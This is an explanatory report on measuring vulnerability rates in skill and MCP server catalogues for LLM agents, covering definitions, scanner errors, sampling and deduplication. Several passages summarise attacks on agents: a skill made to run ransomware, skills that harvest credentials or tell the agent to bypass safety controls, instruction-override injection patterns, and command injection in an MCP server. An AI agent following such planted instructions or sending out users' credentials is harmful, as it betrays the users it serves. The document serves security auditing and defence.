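# Measuring vulnerability rates in third-party tool catalogues for LLM agents

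## Tool catalogues for agents and what an audit of one reports

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a user's request by taking actions, such as running a command or searching a database. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses the next one, until it judges the task done. Examples include Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers. Users can extend these agents with components written by other people. Public catalogues list tens of thousands of such components, and users who install one usually have to trust an author they don't know.

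Security researchers and companies audit these catalogues by inspecting some or all of the listed components and reporting what share is vulnerable or malicious. The published shares range from under 1% to over 40%, which is too wide a range to help anyone decide whether to install a component. They vary partly because of what the components are and how catalogues distribute them, and partly because of the steps auditors take to get from a catalogue to a percentage.

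### Skills and MCP servers

The catalogues hold two main kinds of component. The simpler kind is the skill, a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. This file has metadata (at least a name and a description) followed by written instructions for a task. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. In the Agent Skills format, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the whole SKILL.md. It then follows the instructions, and may run the scripts or open the other files.

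Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, which presented the format, uses a skill for handling PDF files as its example. The skill's SKILL.md refers to two other files. One of them, forms.md, explains how to fill in forms, and the agent opens it only when there is a form to fill in. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts every form field from a PDF. The agent can run this script without first reading it into the model's context, so an auditor has to look at both the prose and the code.

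The same skill can work in several agents. In April 2026, GitHub added a command that installs skills directly from code repositories for use in agents including GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI (GitHub, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom integration that every new data source used to require. The application that contains the model uses a built-in client to connect to one or more programs called MCP servers. Under the MCP specification, a server can offer data, prepared messages and tools. A tool is a function that the model can execute. To use one, the client sends the server the tool's name and some arguments, for instance the tool "search" with the query "otters". The server does the searching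 and returns the result for the model to read. Some servers run on a remote machine that the agent reaches over the internet, and others run locally after the user downloads them.

MCP servers are widely used. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main libraries for building clients and servers when they released the protocol's current version in July 2026.

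### What a component may do once installed

Skills and local MCP servers usually run with the agent's own permissions. If the agent can read the user's home directory and open network connections, a script inside a skill can too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills and MCP servers with older add-ons such as browser extensions. A browser runs its extensions in a sandbox, which limits their access to the rest of the computer. Skills and MCP servers are not sandboxed by default, and an agent may run them without a person watching each step.

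The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* says that a client that sets up local servers with one click must show the user the exact command it will run and ask for approval. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox, which leaves that decision to the makers of client software. A remote server's code runs on someone else's machine and has no direct access to the user's files, but the server still receives whatever the agent sends it, and the model reads whatever the server sends back.

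User approval is a weak safeguard if the user does not know what the component will do. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers at Cato CTRL, a security research group, took a skill that supposedly created GIF images and made it download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open connections without further approval. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read all the bundled files of any other skill before using it, but that is a lot of work for a simple task such as converting an image.

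### Catalogues that host and catalogues that index

A catalogue can store components or link to them. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, stores versioned copies of each skill and accepts uploads from anyone whose GitHub account is old enough, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page. ClawHub runs automated checks on what people publish and can hide a release that fails them.

Skills.sh, which the web company Vercel operates, is an index of skills stored in outside code repositories. It ranks the skills by number of installs and shows the results of security audits by partner companies. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the directory drops a skill only if it fails every partner audit, and Vercel does not guarantee that the rest are safe. MCP servers have an official index, the MCP Registry, which the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) opened as a preview in September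 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the Registry holds descriptions of servers, while their code is kept in general-purpose package stores such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub.

Indexes can grow large because adding an entry takes so little effort. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) recorded the sizes of three skill catalogues on 9 March 2026: ClawHub offered 18,412 skills, Skills.sh offered 86,800, and SkillsDirectory, which also refers to outside repositories, offered 36,109.

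The difference between hosting catalogues and indexes matters for security as well as for counting. The operator of a hosting catalogue holds the files that users install and can scan or withdraw them. The operator of an index controls only the entry, and the code behind it can change, move or disappear after listing. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills that were no longer present in the repositories to which the indexes pointed. They also found 121 skills whose index entries pointed to seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. An auditor who downloads a skill through an index therefore has no assurance that users will later receive the same files.

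### The steps of an audit

Audits of add-ons for language models predate skills and MCP. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) reviewed the descriptions of 268 ChatGPT plugins by hand, tested the suspicious ones, and found numerous plugins with potential risks. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024) covered plugins and the custom versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT Store, and concluded that the outside services behind these apps posed significant risks to users' data.

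With tens of thousands of components, reading everything by hand is no longer possible, and auditors rely on software for most of the inspection. The work then has six steps:

1. Define what makes a component vulnerable. Some auditors look only for deliberate malware, and others include careless code or practices that could become dangerous.
2. List the components. The result is the sampling frame, the list from which the audit draws what it inspects. Auditors usually obtain it by crawling a catalogue's website or querying its programming interface.
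3. Sample from the list. An audit may take a random selection, or everything that remains after the auditors have removed duplicates and dead links.
4. Detect vulnerabilities. The auditors run one or more scanners over the sample. A scanner is a tool that inspects a component and returns a verdict or a list of findings.
5. Check the scanner. People with security experience examine some of the components themselves and compare their judgement with the scanner's.
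6. Report a rate, normally the number of flagged components divided by the number inspected.

An early mistake affects the final result. If the list leaves out half of a catalogue, the scanners never check that half, and if the definition is too broad, even a perfect scanner will produce too high a number. Auditors also differ in how much they trust the fourth step. Some count each flag as a finding. Holzbauer and colleagues had no reliable collection of known malicious skills to test the scanners on, so they treated each flag as an alert and looked for an innocent explanation in the surrounding GitHub project. Reviewers then assessed a sample of the flagged projects themselves.

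### How a scanner's errors enter the rate

An invented example shows how far a count of flags can stray from the truth. Suppose that a catalogue holds 1,000 components and that 100 of them are vulnerable under the auditors' definition. The auditors scan all 1,000, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

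Prevalence is the true share of components that meet the definition (in this table, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%). The flag rate is the share of components that the scanner flags (170 out of 1,000, or 17%). Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of vulnerable components that the scanner flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of sound components that it does not flag (810 out of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged components that are vulnerable (80 out of 170, or 47%).

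So a scanner that judges nine out of ten sound components correctly is still wrong more often than right when it raises a flag. The reason is that sound components are so much more numerous. One tenth of 900 is 90, which is more than the 80 vulnerable components that the scanner finds. The flag rate adds the two groups together:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

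With the numbers from the table this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17.

Suppose the same scanner inspects a catalogue in which only 10 of 1,000 components are vulnerable. It correctly flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 sound ones, for a flag rate of 10.7%. Prevalence is a tenth of what it was in the first catalogue, but the flag rate is only a little more than a third lower, and precision is down to about 7%. Even a catalogue with no vulnerable components would have a flag rate of 10%. The flag rate can also understate prevalence. A scanner that never flagged a sound component but missed one in five vulnerable ones would report 8% for the first catalogue, whose true prevalence is 10%.

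Sensitivity and specificity are properties of the scanner, at least when the components it scans are similar. Precision also depends on the catalogue, so a scanner with 90% precision on one catalogue may not have 90% precision on another.

In a real audit, the scanner supplies only the bottom row of the table, 170 components flagged and 830 not flagged. To fill in the rest, reviewers have to check which components are actually vulnerable, including among those the scanner did not flag. If they check only the flagged components, they can estimate precision, but they will not find the 20 vulnerable components that the scanner missed.

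### A study of 31,132 skills

Liu and colleagues published details of each of the six steps, from the definition to the hand check, so readers can trace how they reached their figure. In December 2025, about two months after skills arrived in Claude Code, they crawled two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both gather skills from public repositories, and neither requires a security review. They collected 42,447 skills, 27,365 from skills.rest and 15,082 from skillsmp.com. They then removed duplicates, skills with very short instructions, skills in languages other than English and skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132 to analyse.

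They inspected these with SkillScan, their own scanner, which combines fixed rules with language models' judgement. It flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. Some skills, 5.2% of the total, showed patterns that the researchers considered strongly suggestive of malicious intent. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, and the scanner had a precision of 86.7% and a sensitivity of 82.5% against their labels.

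Liu and colleagues report as their main result that 26.1% of skills contain at least one vulnerability, but in the table's terms this is a flag rate. It could mean that about one skill in four will steal data, has a weakness that a careful programmer would fix, or only contains something that set off the scanner. Which of these it measures depends first on what Liu and colleagues counted as a vulnerability.

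## Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

Auditors call a component vulnerable for at least four different reasons:

- Confirmed malice: the author built the component to do harm.
- Exploitable flaw: the author made a mistake that an attacker can use.
- Insecure practice: the author skipped a precaution, although nobody has shown how to attack the component as a result.
- Dangerous capability: the component can do something that would be harmful in the wrong hands, such as running shell commands, because its job requires it.

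A component can fit several of these descriptions at once. The share of skills an audit flags can be well under 1% or as high as 70%, depending on which descriptions it counts.

### Malice, flaws, practices and capabilities

To call a skill malicious, an auditor needs evidence of its author's intent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions. The skill has to show at least one of six behaviours: stealing credentials, sending out sensitive data, downloading and running outside code, taking more permissions than its stated function needs, telling the agent to bypass safety controls, or hiding functions that its description doesn't mention. The implementation also has to point to deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

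They applied this definition to 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the two marketplaces that Liu and colleagues had crawled a month earlier. A scan flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious, and the researchers ran these in isolation. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools such as credential managers and penetration-testing utilities, which test a system's defences by attacking it.

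Confirming that a skill is malicious takes so much work that a count of malicious skills is usually a minimum. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of skills on ClawHub, reports 76 confirmed by hand, but there was not time to review everything the scanners had flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) reviewed all 620 skills that its scanner flagged in a collection of about 150,000 and confirmed 400 as malicious, or roughly 0.3% of the collection.

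A component can have a flaw even if its author meant well. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) gives the example of Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into Markdown text. Markdownify has to fetch pages to do this, but it would fetch almost any address, including pages on the private network where the server runs, which outsiders can't normally reach. An attacker who could influence the agent's request could therefore read those pages through the agent. A contributor added a check that refuses private addresses, but a user soon pointed out ways around it. A complete fix would remove the flaw without removing the server's ability to fetch web pages.

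The most common insecure practice is the unpinned dependency. Many components rely on software packages written by other people, and their authors can pin a package by naming the exact version to install. If they name no version, users get the newest one, and anyone who takes over the package can send them malicious code, though usually no such attack has happened. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Maliciousness* that 99% of skills that declared a dependency (2,830 of 2,871) left at least one unpinned. An audit that treats this practice as a vulnerability will flag nearly every skill that has dependencies.

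Pandey and colleagues also measured capability separately from malice. They inspected 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com and recorded three things about each one:

| Measurement | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials | 4,431 | 70% |
| Carries risk, judged by how far its capabilities reach and what could go wrong | 3,089 | 49% |
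| Receives a threat verdict, meaning that it looks malicious or suspicious | 338 | 5.4% |

The threat verdict is based on a language model's score, and human review of the flagged skills was still under way, so the 5.4% is the share of skills flagged, not the share confirmed as malware. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had no threat verdict. The researchers also read 140 randomly chosen skills without a threat verdict in full and found no missed threats, so most of these 1,306 are probably legitimate tools with broad capabilities.

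The definition of a vulnerability can change which catalogue looks worse. ClawHub had a higher share of skills carrying risk than skillsmp.com (65.6% against 39.0%), but a lower share with signs of a threat (3.6% against 6.6%). Pandey and colleagues do not rank the two catalogues on this basis, because they drew the two samples differently and measured popularity by stars on skillsmp.com and by downloads on ClawHub.

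### The fourteen patterns of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly. Their definition takes in malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. They took four broad categories from established lists of security threats, then read 500 skills to work out which specific patterns occur in practice. This gave them 14 patterns, each with a fixed severity:

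| Category | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: instructions that manipulate the agent | Instruction override, hidden instructions, exfiltration commands | Behaviour manipulation | None |
| Data exfiltration: ways to get sensitive data out | Environment variable harvesting, context leakage | External transmission, file system enumeration | None |
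| Privilege escalation: access beyond the skill's stated purpose | Credential access | Running commands as administrator | Excessive permissions |
| Supply chain: outside code that could turn harmful | External script fetching, obfuscated code | None | Unpinned dependencies |

High-severity patterns strongly suggest malice or create an immediate risk. Medium-severity patterns could come from carelessness or an attack, and low-severity ones usually come from carelessness. A skill takes the severity of its worst pattern, so one with an unpinned dependency (low) and obfuscated code (high) counts once, as high.

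Fixing severity in advance lets other researchers apply the same rule, because nobody has to make a judgement about each skill. But it also means that a pattern gets the same severity whatever it is used for. Two of the examples that Liu and colleagues print from their dataset show no harm on their own. The example of credential access, which is always rated high, is a script that reads an access token for a service the skill uses. Any program that logs in to a service has to do something similar. The example of external transmission is a script that posts alerts, along with the computer's name, to an address taken from its configuration, although they define this pattern as sending data, without the user's consent, to addresses written into the code.

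The category names need similar care. Liu and colleagues report data exfiltration in 13.3% of skills, but this means only that those skills contain a pattern from that category, not that anyone saw them send data out. They admit that some boundaries between categories are judgement calls. For example, reading a cloud password from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to programs) counts as data exfiltration, while reading the same password from a file counts as privilege escalation.

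The same pattern code can also mean different things in different papers. In Liu and colleagues' list, SC1 means unpinned dependencies and has low severity. Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, use SC1 for command injection, which they rate high, and their list has no pattern for unpinned dependencies.

### What the 26.1% contains

Liu and colleagues divide the 8,126 flagged skills by severity:

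| Worst pattern in the skill | Skills | Share of all 31,132 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| Low | 3,985 | 12.8% |
| Total | 8,126 | 26.1% |

Nearly half of the flagged skills have only low-severity patterns. If the definition of a vulnerability excludes these patterns, 4,141 flagged skills remain and the headline vulnerability rate falls from 26.1% to 13.3%, with the same scanner and the same set of skills.

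Liu and colleagues usually illustrate the low tier with unpinned dependencies, which are a supply-chain pattern. But they counted only 2,296 skills with any supply-chain pattern, so at least 1,689 of the 3,985 low-severity skills must be there for excessive permissions alone. Their invented example of excessive permissions is a skill that fixes formatting errors in code but asks to read and write every file on the computer.

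This estimate is rough because the published counts aren't fully consistent. The four category totals add up to 10,309 for 8,126 skills, so at most 2,183 skills can belong to more than one category, but the paper reports 3,594.

The high tier is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues label it "likely malicious", but their manual review only partly supports that label. They examined the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, which were all in the high tier, confidently classified, and had patterns from at least two categories. They found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. The other 64 behaved in ways that could have been careless or malicious, such as backing up data to a misconfigured address.

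In a separate test, the researchers ran 25 high-severity skills in isolation, and 18 did what the scanner had predicted, such as reading credentials or connecting to the flagged domains. This shows that the code works, but not what its author intended, because a legitimate skill may also need to read a credential and open a connection. Liu, Chen and colleagues required signs of intent and found a rate of 0.16% in a later, larger collection from the same marketplaces. The high tier's 5.2% is more than thirty times that. Differences between the collections and scanners may explain part of the gap, but a pattern that suggests malice is also much easier to find than proof of it.

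The scanner's 86.7% precision, reported in the previous section, measures how often it was right under the broad definition, because the two researchers who labelled the test skills worked from the same 14 patterns. It does not measure how many of the flagged skills would hurt a user. Liu and colleagues advise reading the 26.1% as patterns that warrant review.

### Security tools that are dangerous by design

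The definition matters most for security-testing skills. A penetration-testing skill has to look for passwords and list sensitive files because an attacker would. Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,218 skills by purpose. The scanner flagged 60 of the 89 security tools, or 67.4%, the highest rate of any group.

The researchers then reviewed 60 flagged security skills by hand. In 68.3% of cases the behaviour was consistent with a legitimate tool. The other 31.7% showed real signs of a vulnerability, such as a deceptive description or hidden transmission of data. Multiplying the two rates gives an adjusted figure for the group:

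0.674 × 0.317 = 0.214, or 21.4%

This calculation assumes that none of the unflagged security skills was vulnerable. The scanner's precision also depends on the definition of a vulnerability. If a security tool counts as vulnerable only when it does something beyond its stated job, precision on this group is 31.7%.

The adjusted rate of 21.4% is below the 26.1% for all skills, although Liu and colleagues describe it as still above the ecosystem average. It is also well below the 38.7% for the sample it came from, which was chosen to include many skills with scripts.

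The adjustment also makes the comparison between groups uneven. The scanner flagged 54.5% of system administration skills, which often need administrator rights for their work. The researchers did not adjust that figure, though a similar review might have lowered it. The paper's claim that security skills are 3.5 times as likely to contain vulnerabilities as documentation skills relies on the unadjusted 67.4%. With the adjusted figure of 21.4%, security skills are almost level with documentation skills, at 19.4%.

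Excluding security tools makes little difference to the vulnerability rate for the catalogue as a whole. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would lower the rate from 26.1% to 24.8%. The choice matters more in an audit that looks only for threats. Offensive security tools account for about a third of the skills in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat, and they regard whether such tools belong in a marketplace as a policy question.

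One way to separate a capability from a threat is to ask whether the skill's task requires it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) recommends this check to reduce false alarms, along with keeping attacks separate from insecure code and poor documentation. *SkillSentry* (2026) presents a scanner that applies the idea by running each skill. It checks whether an effect, such as a file leaving the computer, disappears when the skill is switched off, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. In the developers' tests, existing scanners that relied on language models or agents wrongly flagged 43% to 54% of the harmless skills in one benchmark, which the developers attribute to judging a skill by its code or description alone.

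### Counting only disclosed vulnerabilities

Auditors can avoid many of these judgement calls by counting only flaws that someone has reported publicly and others have validated. The main source is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number.

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the list for flaws related to the Model Context Protocol that had been disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. They started with 119 records and narrowed them down in four steps:

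1. They removed duplicates and records that the list's operators had rejected or only reserved, which left 108.
2. They removed 72 records in which "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging, which left 36.
3. They removed 8 records that mentioned the protocol only in passing, which left 28.
4. They removed 4 records that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

Of the 24 flaws, 21 are rated critical or high in severity. Three are in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. In one of them, the server passed unchecked text from the agent into a Git command, so an attacker could use that text to run other commands on the computer. But only 11 of the 24 flaws are in MCP servers. Another 8 are in client programs and 5 are in the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. Users would not pick either of these from a catalogue.

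Shi and colleagues ran a similar search and counted many more. They also searched records up to February 2026, looking for "MCP" in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government database built on the CVE list. They judged that 35 of the 116 entries they found concerned open-source MCP servers. They then searched the GitHub pages of 100 popular MCP server projects for security reports, which added 18 flaws and brought the total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of the 53 vulnerabilities, 27 were command injection, the type of flaw just described in mcp-server-git.

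The two teams searched pools of similar size from closely related databases, but one found 11 flaws in servers and the other found 35. Even a definition based on public records leaves room for judgement about which records are complete and which software counts as an MCP server.

Dividing the 45 vulnerable servers by the 100 projects would not give the share of popular MCP servers that are vulnerable, because the two numbers describe different groups. Shi and colleagues chose the 100 projects by popularity, while most of the vulnerabilities came from a database that covers any server. They do not state how many of the 45 servers are among the 100 projects.

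Dividing by the number of all existing servers would not work either, because a rate needs a denominator of components that someone inspected, and no one has inspected most MCP servers. A server gets a CVE record only if someone looks for a flaw, finds one and reports it. He and colleagues point out that if the developer fixes the flaw quietly, there is no record. Databases can also miss flaws that are documented elsewhere. Shi and colleagues, for example, added 18 flaws from GitHub that were missing from the database records they had collected.

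A server with no disclosed vulnerabilities may be sound, or researchers may never have examined it. A server with disclosed vulnerabilities may be safe by now. For example, Anthropic fixed the flaws in mcp-server-git in December 2025, and users with a later version no longer have them. Disclosed vulnerabilities are more useful for studying which mistakes developers make and how long they take to correct them. In Shi and colleagues' data, a fix took 37 days on average, and 4 of 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable afterwards.

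### One backup skill under four definitions

A hypothetical skill that backs up a user's notes shows how much the verdict on a single component can vary. The skill reads an access token from an environment variable and sends the notes and the token to a storage address that the user has entered in a settings file. Its description explains all of this. It connects using a common software package whose version the author has not pinned.

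| Definition | Vulnerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed malice | No | The skill sends the data where the user wants it and hides nothing. |
| Exploitable flaw | Not as described | Only the user can change the address. |
| Insecure practice | Yes | The package is unpinned. |
| Dangerous capability | Yes | The skill can read a credential and send data over the network. |

Whether the skill has an exploitable flaw depends on who can set its storage address. If the skill also accepted an address from a file inside the folder it backs up, anyone who shared a folder with the user could redirect the notes and the token to their own server. That would be an exploitable flaw, but it would be missing from any dataset of disclosed vulnerabilities until someone found and reported it.

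The original skill would count as vulnerable under Liu and colleagues' patterns because of the unpinned package, which puts it in at least the low tier. If the scanner took the token for a harvested environment variable, the skill would move into the high tier, among the 5.2% that the researchers call likely malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues might also flag it at first, since they plant fake credentials in their test environment and review any skill that sends one out. Their reviewers would then compare the skill's behaviour with its description, and should clear it.

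Liu and colleagues also found a real backup skill that was harmful. It had 2,847 downloads and promised "seamless cloud backup", but its script collected access keys from environment variables, along with other login data, and sent them to a hard-coded address that the skill's author had disguised as a backup service. An audit of capabilities would classify this skill and the invented one the same way, because both can read credentials and send data over the network.

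## Choosing the catalogue, the unit and the sample

After defining a vulnerability, auditors pick one or more catalogues, list what is in them, decide what counts as one component, and inspect either the whole list or a sample. Each of these choices can change the reported rate by several percentage points, even if the scanner makes no mistakes.

### Listing what a catalogue contains

Catalogues rarely offer a complete list for download, so auditors build one from the website or its API. ClawHub returns its skills page by page. The crawler behind *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) went through every page to collect the skills' names, then requested each skill's files and metadata. It skipped very large files and files that weren't text, which saved bandwidth but means that a scanner working from the dataset would miss any harmful compiled program.

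Other catalogues are harder to list in full. Liu and colleagues crawled skillsmp.com by searching for each letter and digit. If a search function returns only the top results for each query, a crawl like this misses the rest. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a later collection from the same two marketplaces, combined searches with the category pages of skillsmp.com. It crawled skills.rest partly in random order so that popular skills and names early in the alphabet would not dominate.

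A catalogue's entry rules also affect which skills it lists. Holzbauer and colleagues explain that Skills.sh adds a skill when someone downloads it with the site's command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on. A rate for Skills.sh therefore covers only skills that at least one person has downloaded. ClawHub lists what authors upload, whether or not anyone installs it.

The date of the crawl matters too, because the catalogues grow so fast. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of skills that expose passwords and keys, is one of several that counted the skills on skillsmp.com within a few months:

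| Date of crawl | Skills on skillsmp.com | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15,082 | Liu and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 73,193 | A later crawl cited by Pandey and colleagues |
| 12 February 2026 | 170,226 | *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* |
| 20 March 2026 | 148,155 | *OpenSkillRisk* |

Some of the increase may come from more thorough crawling. The counts also don't measure quite the same thing, because the February figure includes both active and historical skills, while the March figure covers only skills whose files the researchers could process.

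ClawHub also grew quickly, from 33,399 skills on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, according to Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026). An audit from March would have covered about half of the June catalogue at best. The March figure is uncertain because Xiong and Zhang reconstructed it from later records, and Holzbauer and colleagues had recorded only 18,412 skills eleven days earlier. Either ClawHub grew by about 80% in that time or the two teams counted different things.

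### From index entries to files

An entry in a catalogue is of no use to an auditor who can't download the skill behind it. Holzbauer and colleagues collected skills from three catalogues and added skills that they found by searching GitHub's public activity records:

| Source | Entries indexed | Skills retrieved | Skills added after removing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 16,755 |
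| SkillsDirectory | 32,896 | 17,611 | 17,611 |
| Skills.sh | 79,735 | 125,928 | 112,231 |
| GitHub | 142,824 | 136,095 | 91,583 |
| Total | | | 238,180 |

They retrieved every skill they had indexed on ClawHub, which hosts its own files, but just over half of those on SkillsDirectory. Most of the missing skills belong to a single collection of 13,304 in a part of a large repository that their crawl left out. It makes up 40% of the SkillsDirectory entries, so a rate based on the 17,611 skills they retrieved could be far from the true rate for the catalogue.

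The researchers could directly download only 55,366 of the 79,735 skills listed on Skills.sh. Repositories had changed since the catalogues indexed them, which accounts for many of the 21,800 dead references mentioned earlier. A further 3,991 repositories no longer contained the skills that Skills.sh attributed to them, and 188 had become private or required a login. But the researchers also searched the repositories linked from Skills.sh and found 77,456 more skill folders. More than half of the skills they gathered through Skills.sh are therefore not listed there, so a user browsing the site would not find them.

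The GitHub search added 91,583 skills that the researchers had not obtained from any of the three catalogues. These help show how many skills are public, but they also mean that a rate for all 238,180 skills would not be the rate for any catalogue that people use.

### Removing copies

The four sources yielded 296,389 skills, and about one in five was a copy of another. Many catalogues point to the same GitHub repositories, and authors often copy each other's work. If auditors left the copies in, a popular skill with one flaw could count dozens of times.

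The usual way to find copies is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that is the same for identical files and almost certainly different for any others. This catches only exact copies. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a skill with 41 copies in 35 repositories. The instructions are identical in every copy, but the metadata at the top of the file differs, so each copy has its own hash and counts as a separate skill.

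Hashing can also merge skills that are different. *OpenSkillRisk* compared only the SKILL.md files, after tidying their formatting, so two skills with the same instructions but different scripts would count as one. If an attacker had copied a harmless skill and changed only its script, deduplication might have removed the harmful version. Deduplicating and removing short and non-English skills together cut the collection from 224,270 skills to 175,891.

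In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a tool that also recognises modified copies by comparing the metadata, instructions and code of two skills. They applied it to 137,470 skills. Hashing alone removed 20,016 exact copies, or 14.6%. Grouping the skills that the tool linked left 56,043 groups, which suggests that the collection had 2.45 times as many entries as distinct skills.

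That ratio depends heavily on how the grouping works. If skill A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. The largest group contains 61,651 skills, nearly half the collection, which are unlikely to all be versions of one skill. Without that group, the remaining 75,819 skills fall into 56,042 groups, a ratio of only 1.35. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such chains make the ratio sensitive to small changes in the tool's threshold.

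Even when similar skills are grouped correctly, keeping only one from each group can hide malware from a security audit. Zhu and colleagues found 22 skills that install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. The tool linked these to very similar skills, most of which did not contain the malware, apparently because the attackers had added it to legitimate skills. An auditor could easily keep the clean version and drop the harmful one. Auditors can safely remove exact copies of a whole skill folder, but modified copies need separate inspection.

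### Listings, skills, repositories and installs

After removing copies, auditors still have to decide what one unit is. They can count listings (entries in a catalogue), distinct skills, repositories that contain skills, or installs. An invented example with three skills shows the difference:

| Skill | Repository | Listings | Installs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 2 | 9,000 | No |
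| B | First | 1 | 900 | Yes |
| C | Second | 1 | 100 | No |

One flagged skill gives four different rates: 1 of 4 listings (25%), 1 of 3 skills (33%), 1 of 2 repositories (50%) and 900 of 10,000 installs (9%). The rate per skill suits a catalogue operator who has to review every skill once. The rate per install is closer to the risk users take, because it gives more weight to the skills that many people install. The rate per repository tends to be much higher than either, because one flagged skill marks the whole repository.

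Holzbauer and colleagues give flag rates for all skills and for popular ones on Skills.sh. They counted a skill as flagged if at least one scanner flagged it:

| Skills on Skills.sh | Inspected | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62,219 | 12,004 | 19.29% |
| In repositories with over 1,000 stars | 7,725 | 1,656 | 21.44% |
| With over 1,000 installs | 755 | 122 | 16.16% |

Skills with over 1,000 installs have a flag rate only about three percentage points lower than the average. This is still a rate per skill, so a skill with a million installs counts the same as one with 1,001. Skills in repositories with many stars have a slightly higher flag rate than average. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark for a whole repository, so a skill in a well-known software project can have thousands of stars without having many users of its own.

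A true rate per install could differ more from the rate per skill, because a few skills attract most of the interest. On ClawHub, the most downloaded tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, as Xiong and Zhang found. Suppose that a scanner flagged 10% of those skills and 28% of all the others. The rate per skill would be 26.2%, but the rate per download would be much lower:

0.4693 × 10% + 0.5307 × 28% = 19.6%

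The opposite would happen if popular skills were flagged more often, and the evidence on this is mixed. Pandey and colleagues found that the share of skills with signs of a threat fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded skills in their ClawHub sample to 2.0% among the most downloaded. On skillsmp.com, where they measured popularity by stars, they found no trend. The share of skills carrying risk, which depends on what a skill is able to do, rose with popularity in both catalogues.

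Few auditors report a rate per install, partly because install counts are unreliable. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counts out of their analysis because the reporting misses some installs. Download counts are more complete, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the skill.

### Skills that disappear before the audit

Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 of the 42,447 skills they had collected, or 17.3%, because they pointed to repositories that no longer existed. If platforms and authors delete harmful skills more often than others, the remaining skills will make the catalogue look safer than it was when people were installing from it.

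Liu and colleagues warn about this bias but do not calculate how large it could be. Their counts allow a rough calculation, which is not in their paper. Adding the 7,353 deleted skills to the 31,132 analysed ones gives 38,485, and the flag rate for this larger group depends on what the deleted skills contained:

| Assumption about the deleted skills | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None would have been flagged | 8,126 | 21.1% |
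| Flagged at the same rate as the others | 10,045 | 26.1% |
| Flagged at twice the rate of the others | 11,964 | 31.1% |
| All would have been flagged | 15,479 | 40.2% |

The bounds are rough because some deleted skills may have been duplicates or too short to analyse, and would have been excluded anyway. Both extremes are also unlikely, because authors often reorganise or abandon repositories for reasons unrelated to security, but platforms do remove dangerous skills. More than a hundred skills disappeared after Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the marketplaces, so anyone who repeats the audit will be examining a slightly safer catalogue.

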